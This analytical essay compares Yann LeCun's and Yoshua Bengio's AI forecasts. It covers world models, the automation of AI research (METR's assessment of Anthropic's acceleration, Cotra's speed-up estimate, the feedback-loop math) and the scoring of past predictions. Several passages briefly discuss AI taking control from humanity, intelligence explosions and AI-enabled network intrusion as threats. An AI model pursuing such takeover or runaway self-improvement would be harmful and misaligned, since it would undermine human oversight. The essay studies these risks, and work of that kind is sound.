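Machines can also learn from watching with designs other than LeCun's. In November the company Runway released Praxis-1, a model with 27 billion weights that predicts video and robot movements together (Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026)). It learns mostly from videos that show an activity from the outside, rather than from demonstrations in which people control robots remotely. If Praxis-1 or a similar model succeeds, LeCun will have been right that machines need to learn from video, but wrong to consider predicting the video itself a mistake.

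### Full generality and great consequence

An AI that can't clear a table is not fully general, but it might still be able to transform science or do great harm. Bengio can accept that such an AI is not fully general without weakening his warnings, because they concern what AI could do with the abilities it has.

Stephen Hawking could barely move for decades and still changed physics, which shows that a scientist does not need physical skill. But he had grown up walking around and handling objects, so LeCun could reply that he had the understanding of the physical world that robots lack. The AI proofs of 2026 are better evidence for Bengio that at least one science, mathematics, can change a great deal without that understanding, since they came from models that by LeCun's account have very little of it.

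Experimental science depends more on the physical world. People could carry out the experiments an AI designs, but they would limit how much time it saved. If AI speeds up a fraction *s* of a project by a factor of *k* and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose reading, calculating and writing take up 40 percent of a biology project, and AI does them 100 times faster. The whole project would be only about 1.7 times faster, because the cells still take as long to grow. In a field where reading, calculating and writing make up 90 percent of the work, the same AI would make projects about nine times faster. An AI that chose better experiments could save more time, since it would need fewer of them. LeCun therefore has a good argument that change will be uneven and often slow, but this doesn't show that it will be small.

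LeCun's argument is weaker when it comes to danger, because an AI needs only one very harmful ability to be dangerous. Breaking into computer networks, for example, doesn't require knowing how a cup slides across a table. Some other threats do involve practical laboratory skill, which a person working with the AI would have to supply. That is an obstacle, but it gives little protection against misuse by skilled people, which is one of the dangers Bengio has in mind.

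LeCun could answer that taking control from humanity would require long plans in a world full of people who fight back, and that AI can't make such plans without a good world model. This is a reasonable argument that systems like today's couldn't take over. But he also said at Brown that AI agents may be dangerous because they can't predict the results of their actions. By his own reasoning, a poor understanding of the world can prevent some kinds of harm and cause others.

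### Results that would favor each man

A fair test would give a JEPA planner and a vision-language-action model the same robot, the same 60 hours of robot recordings and similar amounts of computing. Researchers would then test both in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, on chores neither had practiced. LeCun's case would be much stronger if the planner succeeded in most kitchens while the other model kept failing, even with larger language models and more demonstrations. If the other model did as well or better, language training would look like a sound basis for physical skill, and LeCun's claim that AI needs a different foundation would be much weaker.

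Bengio's case does not depend on how well AI performs in kitchens. The strongest evidence for it would be an AI with poor physical skills that repeatedly made important discoveries in chemistry or medicine while people did the laboratory work, or that caused serious damage through computers alone. His case would be weaker if several more years of progress in mathematics and software brought few such discoveries, and scientists found that the models' ideas kept failing for practical reasons an experienced technician would have foreseen.

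Rapid progress with JEPA would support part of each man's view. If larger world models keep improving as predictably as RoboJEPA did, LeCun may be right about how to build human-level AI and Bengio about how soon it will arrive.

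## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Faster research would bring human-level AI sooner, whichever design leads to it, and AI companies now use their own models to do part of that research. On September 28, 2026, Bengio, Hinton and about 20 other researchers warned that this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, who according to Stan wrote in a personal capacity. People in such jobs see evidence that outsiders don't, but their companies are worth more if investors expect rapid progress.

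LeCun said in Seoul two weeks later that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly leap ahead of everything else. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because progress made in small steps can still become very fast if each step takes less time than the one before. The speedup also only has to start in one field, AI research.

### The feedback loop

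The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work of developing AI into engineering and science. Engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and collect data. Scientists think of hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which experiments should get computing power. At the time, AI helped most with engineering. One company employee at the workshop had used it to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

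The loop that worries Bengio has four steps:

1. AI does part of the work, so a company gets more research done each month.
2. The research produces better software, such as a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power.
3. The company uses the better software to train a more capable model on the same chips, or to run more copies of it.
4. The new model does a larger share of the next round of research, and does it faster.

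Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper, estimates that fully automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more people, because companies can copy software.

A loop like this doesn't have to speed up. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one tends to take more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh this effect against the feedback, assuming that the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose each doubling of all the research effort ever spent yields *r* doublings of software quality. Then, in suitable units,

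software quality = (cumulative research effort)^*r*

Suppose also that AI does all the research and works twice as fast when the software is twice as good. If *r* is 2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 1.41 to double the software. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so it finishes in 71 percent of the time. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple. Each doubling then takes four times as much work as the last, so it takes twice as long even though the AI works twice as fast. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

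| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and an explosion could end after three doublings or after thirty.

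To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, if software quality doubles every 12 months and cumulative research effort every 18, quality doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.5. They concluded that *r* is probably above 1. But companies also gave their researchers much more computing power for experiments in those years. If the extra experiments accounted for half of the 1.5 doublings, the researchers' own contribution would give an *r* of only 0.75, and the loop would slow down. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power is a major obstacle, though they think researchers could find ways around it.

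Other loops could add to this one. The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models several research fields that make each other more productive, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. For instance, better AI might help design better chips, and revenue from AI would pay for more of them. Such effects can offset some of the difficulty of finding new ideas, so an *r* slightly below 1 would not rule out an explosion. These loops would probably be slower than one in software alone, because factories take years to build.

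### From 1 percent to 26 percent

According to Anthropic figures in the September paper, AI did 1 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent by August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

Stan reported that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved had risen from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of work AI does with little supervision is a better measure of automation, because a person can spend all day directing an AI that writes every line.

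Two measurements are too few to establish a trend. If the share grows in a straight line, it will rise by 5 percentage points a month and reach 100 percent in November 2027. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which case the share would pass 90 percent as early as January 2027. It could also stop at 40 percent if AI has taken over the easy work and the remaining work is of a different kind.

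If 26 percent of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A larger speedup would require AI to help a great deal with the other 74 percent.

Bengio and his co-authors wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That agrees with METR's time horizons. A three-month project takes a person about 500 hours, and the trend reaches 500 hours around the end of 2027 at the recent rate of growth, or the end of 2028 at the older rate. But both of these dates assume 50 percent success on tasks that a program can grade, and few research projects can be graded that way.

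### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are self-reported, so an outside check was valuable. METR published one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

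METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR said this number may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

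Like the time horizon, the index has no natural unit, so a steady rate of research could look like acceleration if points are easier to gain at the top of the scale. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so a doubling in the rate of improvement on them doesn't mean that models improved twice as fast at choosing a research direction.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, then on a simple reading 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so with AI's help alone it would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is right, it would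 be progressing about 1.3 times as fast with AI's help alone.

Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR disclosed that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other AI developers. Even with access to all the evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret some of it.

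Anthropic may have had a reason to exaggerate, since it was about to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Its public statements had also been cautious. In an August report, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report.

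The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps.

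The first is to separate software from computing power. A model's ability depends on both, and AI researchers improve only the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and a share *s* of past progress came from software, then doubling overall progress requires software to improve

1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if software accounted for two thirds of past progress, and 3 times if it accounted for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the doubling itself is uncertain. The growth rates that Bengio and colleagues published in 2024 imply that software accounted for only 39 percent, which would require a factor of about 3.6.

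Next, Cotra separates the researchers' work from the experiments they run. She assumes that both matter equally, in a formula economists call Cobb–Douglas:

rate of software progress = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up easy ideas sooner than they would have at the old pace, so the same rate of progress takes more labor. She therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain. She compares the result to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less than researchers in the bubble, because they would have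 to coordinate with each other.

The assumption that labor and experiments matter equally has a large effect, and nobody has measured their weights well. Making software improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6 times as much labor if the weights are equal, about 4 times as much if labor has a weight of 70 percent and experiments 30, and about 21 times as much if those weights are reversed.

Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to her figure. This is weak support, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI slowed programmers down in some cases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

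The 26 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Even if the work AI did with little supervision took researchers no time, they would have to do the other 74 percent more than seven times as fast to finish ten days' work in one. AI has improved since August, and working closely with an AI may save a lot of time, so a tenfold speed-up isn't impossible. But the mismatch suggests that either the speed-up is less than tenfold or the 26 percent figure misses much of what AI contributes.

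Cotra argues that better AI will speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a similar date for fully automated AI research, but says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

Cotra's formulas show how much more labor further acceleration would take. The table assumes that software accounted for half of past progress, that computing power grows no faster than before, and that ideas get no harder to find.

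| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 4 times as fast | 7 times as fast | 49 times as much |
| 10 times as fast | 19 times as fast | 361 times as much |

Human staff could never grow that much, but the number of AI copies might. If automation raised the number of researchers from thousands to millions, labor would grow about a thousandfold and overall progress would be roughly 16 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about three weeks, the kind of speedup Bengio and his co-authors warn about.

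### What could prevent a runaway

That calculation applies the square-root formula far outside the range researchers have observed. Under the formula, extra labor can make up for missing experiments without limit. But answering some questions requires training a model for a week, and even a million researchers would have to wait for the result. AI researchers also need chips to run on. If a company moved half of its experimental computing power to running them, it would, by the same formula, lose 29 percent of its software progress before counting what the AI researchers added.

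Training a leading model can also take months. If each generation takes three months to train, a company can complete only four a year, however clever its researchers are. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods make training more efficient, so a three-month run could take six weeks. That is true, but a company that uses the gain to shorten a run can't also use it to train a larger model.

Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold back the rest, as slow experiments do in biology. If a tenth of the work still needs people, research can go at most ten times as fast. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule about the speed of computers. The remaining tenth could be work that takes judgment, such as designing useful AI evaluations, which models failed to do for METR.

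In another of their models, the expanding pie, people keep finding new work that AI can't do. Anthropic's engineers, for example, used to type code and now spend much of their time directing and reviewing what Claude writes. Progress could be very fast in this model, but people would remain central to it. Toner and colleagues also describe a "fizzle" (*r* below 1), in which AI takes over more and more of the research but discoveries become harder even faster, so abilities level off.

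None of these obstacles seems to have stopped Anthropic so far. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. A year is also too short to rule out the slower obstacles, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff see the newest models first, but AI coding tools also work best for them, because they know the models' weaknesses and their companies build the tools with this kind of work in mind.

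Even runaway progress in AI research might not lead directly to superintelligence. An AI could become far better than people at writing code and designing training methods and still know little about running a factory or treating a patient. Some participants at the CSET workshop thought it obvious that such an AI would be good at most other things too. Others expected developers to have to collect data for each new field, often by slow trial and error. The second view is close to LeCun's, and it is probably his best reply to Bengio on this point. If it is correct, society would have more time to react, though the delay might be short for breaking into computer networks, which is close to programming.

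### Evidence that would separate the two views

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away what doesn't fit. When AI fails at a task such as using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress conclude that it lacks general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that somebody will soon improve. When AI takes over another task, those who expect fast progress see the feedback loop of AI improving AI getting stronger, while those who expect slow progress think AI is finishing off the easy work.

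The two sides would make different predictions about what happens next if they committed to them beforehand. The table adapts some of the signs that Toner and colleagues suggest watching.

| What to watch | Points to a runaway | Points to gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace at Anthropic in late 2027 | Four or more times the old pace | Still about twice the old pace, or less |
| Experiments that use the most computing power | AI designs most of them | People design most of them |
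| Work left for human researchers | Shrinks every few months | New kinds keep appearing |
| Learning a field outside AI | Takes little new data | Takes a costly effort for each field |

The most direct test is to measure the pace again in a year. If AI gives research a single large boost, METR should find about the same doubling. If the gains compound, as Cotra expects, it should find a much larger increase. The calculation would need to use the same index and base period, or people could argue over the method instead of the result.

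The kind of work AI does is easier to follow from month to month. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no standard tests for the top two levels. By November 30, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI agents were running experiments and, in some projects, proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The claim that some tasks resist automation will look much weaker if that changes within a year or two, and much stronger if people are still doing both in 2030 although AI has written nearly all the code since 2026.

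How companies divide their computing power may be better evidence than their announcements. A company that lets AI choose its most expensive experiments must trust the AI's judgment, since a bad choice could waste millions of dollars. But companies rarely publish such figures, and the METR study shows that even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to share them. A widening gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell would be another sign, but outsiders would have to rely on the companies to disclose it. AISI adds that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure it, so the evidence might get worse when it is most needed.

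### What LeCun has answered

LeCun's remarks in Seoul addressed whether to slow AI development, a question the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had raised. 박 reported that he said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet planes. His claim that progress is gradual describes how AI has improved so far. It doesn't address whether AI that does AI research could change the pattern, and he spoke three weeks before METR published its measurements.

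LeCun's exception for software development makes the question harder for him, because much of AI research is software development. He could answer that the decisive part of the research is having new ideas, which he thinks language models can't do. The AI proofs of 2026 weaken that answer for mathematics. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology, because a computer can measure whether a new training method works, but the test may take weeks and use many chips.

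LeCun could also argue that a faster loop would produce better language models sooner but bring them no closer to understanding the physical world. This is consistent with METR's results, which cover well-specified tasks. But the same AI engineers could write code and run experiments for JEPA, and look for the "few conceptual breakthroughs" that he thinks are missing. His expectation of slow progress is based on 70 years in which people did all the research. If AI doubled the pace of work on world models, research that would have lasted until 2040 would be finished around 2033. The gain would be smaller if most of that time were spent waiting for robots to practice.

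## How their earlier forecasts have turned out

LeCun expects slow progress largely because AI researchers have been too optimistic for 70 years. His own forecasts and Bengio's should be tested the same way, but few of those they made before 2026 can be checked yet. One of LeCun's, a 2022 claim about an object on a table, has clearly failed. Bengio's best-known forecast, from 2023, gave a range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, so it could fail before 2043 only if such AI arrived before 2028.

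### What a forecast needs

A forecast can be scored only if it includes a date, a test and a probability. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave no test when he said in late 2023 that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in less than five years, according to OODA Loop. LeCun replied that Huang had a lot to gain from such talk: "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons." Without an agreed test, each could think he had been right two years later, when Huang said AI was already there and LeCun said no robot was nearly as smart as a cat.

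If the forecaster gives a probability, the usual score is

error = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70 percent chance gets an error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 every time. A single result shows little, because even a perfect forecaster who says 70 percent will see no rain three times in ten.

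Counting failed forecasts in 2026 would also make Bengio look better than he may deserve, because some kinds of forecast can be proved wrong much sooner than others. LeCun has made more claims that no model will ever do something. Such a claim can be disproved the next day but never confirmed, because there is always more time. Bengio prefers wide ranges, and a forecast of "in 5 to 20 years" fails only if the event comes early or 20 years pass without it.

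### LeCun's record

Most of LeCun's forecasts come from a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*; a LinkedIn comment quoted in DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023); and a January 2025 discussion at Davos, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. A remark from February 2025 comes from Fortune (2025), and the first and last entries below come from a panel in London that November.

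| When | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | AI will need to learn from unlabeled data, not just labeled examples | No date | Borne out |
| January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Could fail at any time | Failed |
| December 2023 | Human-level AI is "clearly not in the next 5 years" | December 2028 | Not yet due |
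| December 2023 | AI will reach the level of a cat or dog before that of a human | No date | Too vague |
| January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | Not yet due, almost certain to hold |
| January 2025 | Within five years, nobody will use a language model as the central part of an AI system | January 2030 | Not yet due |
| January 2025 | A new kind of AI will appear in three to five years if his team's plan works | January 2028 to January 2030 | Not yet due |
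| January 2025 | Open models will dominate proprietary ones | No date | Too vague |
| February 2025 | Just scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI | No date | Too vague |
| November 2025 | Significant progress toward a new paradigm, perhaps in five to ten years | November 2030 to November 2035 | Not yet due |

LeCun's oldest forecast has held up best. He recalled in London that around 2016 or 2017 he began telling people that labeled examples would not be enough and that they would need self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Language models learn this way, and their success is strong evidence that he was right. He was less perceptive about reinforcement learning. In the 2022 interview, he said it was not fundamental and would become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once machines could learn world models. It has since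 helped turn language models into systems that prove famous theorems.

The failed forecast, from the same interview, was that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. People know this at once, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained it. By 2023, language models trained on text alone could answer such questions correctly. The interview itself may have put the answer into later models' training data, so a fair test would change the details, perhaps to a bowl of soup on a tray that a waiter slides along a counter. Current models answer that version correctly too.

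A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has an accurate picture of the world. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes tests on small artificial worlds. In one, a model had to work out the layout of lily pads from a record of moves between them. Models did well with two or three positions, but their picture of the layout became less accurate as the number grew. In another test, with the board game Othello, models accurately predicted which moves the rules allowed but were bad at inferring where the pieces were. So LeCun can still argue that language models understand the physical world poorly, although he can no longer use his table example to show it.

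LeCun has also adjusted his example of self-driving cars. In 2022 he said "we don't have self driving cars". In January 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying there were no "level-five" self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a person could handle. The newer statement is accurate, but it sets a higher standard. By then, Waymo's driverless taxis had met the earlier standard in several cities.

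LeCun forecast that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, in reply to people who thought it might. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said it "could come as early as 2026". With less than two months left, LeCun is almost certainly right, since even the models that prove theorems did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

LeCun forecast that language models would fall out of use, but whether he proves right may depend on which systems people call language models. He gave the models a "shelf life" of three to five years, and almost two years later the leading AI products still have language models at their core. According to The Decoder, Bengio argued in London that "LLM" was no longer the right name for systems that use tools and take actions. LeCun now calls some of these systems "no longer pure LLMs", so the two could agree in 2030 that nobody uses language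 models any more, even if nothing had replaced them. A better test would be whether the developers of the most widely used AI systems in January 2030 began by training the main network to predict text.

LeCun's forecast of a new kind of AI is hard to prove wrong because it depends on his plan succeeding on schedule. If nothing appears by 2030, he can say the plan ran late. Ten months after Davos, he moved the likely period for a new paradigm from 2028–2030 to 2030–2035. He may have meant only the later dates as a forecast and the earlier ones as a hope.

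LeCun's earliest date for human-level AI has moved later too. In December 2023 he ruled it out before the end of 2028, and in his April 2026 lecture at Brown he ruled it out before spring 2031. The date moved by 28 months in the 28 months between the two statements, so by his reckoning the progress made in that time did not bring human-level AI any closer. He was vaguer about superintelligence. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he was asked at a 2026 summit in India whether it would come soon and answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime.

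### Bengio's record

Bengio greatly shortened his forecast once. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he recalled that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and said he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. In his FAQ two months earlier, he had given his old range as 20 to 100 years. The table also includes a remark from Improve the News' *Claims from Yoshua Bengio* about losing control of AI, an expectation that Hastings-Woodhouse attributed to him in March 2025, and his answer in London.

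| When | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Human-level AI is 20 to 100 years away, or "decades to centuries" | 2040s at the earliest | Withdrawn, not yet due |
| June 2023 | AI's deliberate reasoning may well improve radically in a few years | About 2026 | Borne out |
| June 2023 | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years (95% confidence) | June 2028 to June 2043 | Not yet due |
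| August 2023 | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years (90% confidence) | August 2028 to August 2043 | Not yet due |
| December 2023 | Loss of control over AI in "five years at least, maybe 20" | December 2028 to December 2043 | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | Superintelligence in as little as five years | 2030 at the earliest | Too vague |
| November 2025 | AI at the level of an employee in some engineering work in about five years, if a trend continues | November 2030 | Not yet due, ahead of schedule |

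Bengio's forecast about reasoning was a good one. He wrote in his FAQ that it was "quite possible" that existing proposals would lead to radically better deliberate reasoning within a few years. He also suggested that a superhuman AI might be a generative model of the current type with further training to reason and imagine plans. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. But he gave no probability, and "quite possible" would have been hard to call wrong if progress had stalled.

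Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years is hard to score because he has used it for several different events. In June 2023 he gave it for AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and in August for human-level AI. TIME reported it that year as his estimate for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, and by December he was using nearly the same range for losing control of AI. He treats the first two alike because he thinks a human-level machine would automatically be superhuman, since computers share what they learn so easily. But an AI could outperform people at a vast array of tasks years before it could do every task, and people might never lose control of it.

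This forecast hardly differs from LeCun's until late 2028. If half of the 10 percent outside Bengio's 90 percent range is for an earlier arrival, he gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of arriving before August 2028. LeCun's "clearly not in the next 5 years" might mean 2 percent. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by then, their squared errors will be 0.0025 for Bengio and 0.0004 for LeCun. If it does, both will have been badly wrong, with errors of 0.90 and 0.96. In 2023 they mainly disagreed about the 15 years after August 2028, for which LeCun gave no probability.

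Bengio's earliest date has also moved later. In August 2023 he put it five years away, in 2028, and in March 2025 he again put it five years away, in 2030. Both men's forecasts should be judged by their original dates, because a forecast that is always five years away can never be tested.

His older forecast, which he has withdrawn, has not been proved wrong either. If human-level AI arrives in 2045, that date will fall within the older range but outside the one that replaced it.

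### The London panel

On November 6, 2025, LeCun and Bengio answered the same question at a Financial Times event with the other winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering: Hinton, Huang, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet. The newspaper's AI editor, Madhumita Murgia, asked each winner how many years machines would take to equal the intelligence of a human, or even of a clever animal such as an octopus.

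The Singju Post published a full transcript but misattributed LeCun's and Bengio's answers. Pace reported the exchange with the correct names in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*.

LeCun said human-level AI was "not going to be an event", because abilities would expand gradually in different areas. He said there might be significant progress toward a new paradigm in the next five to ten years, but "it will take longer than we think". Earlier in the discussion, he had said researchers were still "missing something big".

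Bengio saw no reason why machines could not eventually do almost everything people do, though he accepted that they lagged in robotics and spatial understanding. He pointed out that the length of the tasks AI could plan had grown exponentially for six years. If that continued, he said, AI would reach roughly the level of an employee in about five years. But the trend covered only one category of engineering tasks, and he added that AI able to do AI research might speed up everything else. He said people should be "really agnostic" about the future.

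Li said machines had already passed people in some respects, such as recognizing 22,000 kinds of object or translating 100 languages, but would never have the same intelligence as people because they serve different purposes. Huang said AI was "already there" and that the question was academic. Dally thought it was the wrong question because the goal was to help people, not replace them.

Only Hinton put the question in a form people could test. He asked when a machine would always win a debate with a person, and said probably in less than 20 years. Judges would still have to decide who won each debate.

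LeCun's and Bengio's answers are compatible. By 2030, AI could match an employee at some engineering work while researchers are still looking for the new paradigm that LeCun thinks full human-level intelligence requires.

The trend Bengio described matches METR's time horizons, so we can already check it against a year of results. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about 10 hours by November 2026 and about 1,170 hours, or seven months of work, by November 2030. The actual horizon in November 2026 was about 40 hours, which the seven-month trend would not have reached until January 2028. Bengio's extrapolation has therefore been about 14 months too cautious so far. This supports his method, at least on tasks a program can grade.

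### Surprise and bad reasoning

A forecaster can be surprised without having reasoned badly. Someone who correctly gives each of 20 events a 5 percent chance should expect about one of them to happen. Reasoning is bad when the argument doesn't support the conclusion or the forecaster is more confident than the evidence allows, even if the forecast comes true.

In his August 2023 post, Bengio wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its mastery of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. He had argued in papers that such reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing, so it made sense for him to change his forecast.

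The size of the change is harder to justify. Suppose his old range of 20 to 100 years was also a 90 percent range, with equal chances of an earlier or later arrival. He would then have put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 5 percent before ChatGPT, and at 95 percent a few months after it. The standard rule for learning from evidence is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is near / chance of the evidence if AI is far off)

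Raising a probability from 5 to 95 percent moves the odds from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, which requires evidence 361 times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is far off. If the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was ten times as likely if human-level AI is near, the probability should have risen from 5 percent to only about 34 percent. Bengio never put a probability on his old range, and two years of his own research on reasoning had also encouraged him. Still, at least one of his two ranges was probably too narrow. His advice in London to be agnostic fits the evidence better than his 95 percent confidence did.

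LeCun's mistake about the table was in his reasoning. He may have been right that nobody had written down what happens to the object, but a model can still learn it from texts that only imply it, like the joke about the mug that Fridman later put to him. LeCun was also far too confident. Saying "never" amounts to giving a probability of zero, and if the event then happens, the error is 1, the worst possible score.

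LeCun has since revised some of his views. At Davos in January 2025, he said language models were not capable of reasoning or complex planning, and in 2026 he made an exception for mathematics and software. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson writes that he changed his mind sharply around the time of the pandemic, without inventing "convoluted reasons" why the new evidence didn't count. LeCun's exception would be that kind of excuse if no new result could count against his theory, but original discoveries by language models in a field such as biology would still prove him wrong. He has not said how long he expects language models to remain limited outside mathematics and software.

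## What other experts expect and why they disagree

Researchers who survey AI experts ask them for dates and probabilities, which LeCun has not given. Most respondents expect human-level AI later than Bengio did in 2023, and most, like LeCun, doubt that scaling up current systems alone will produce it. But the results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded.

### A panel of experts in 2026

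The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has regularly questioned the same panel, called LEAP, since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on the project, covers 339 experts. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 68 are economists, and the rest are computer scientists or work in the AI industry. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on predicting world events.

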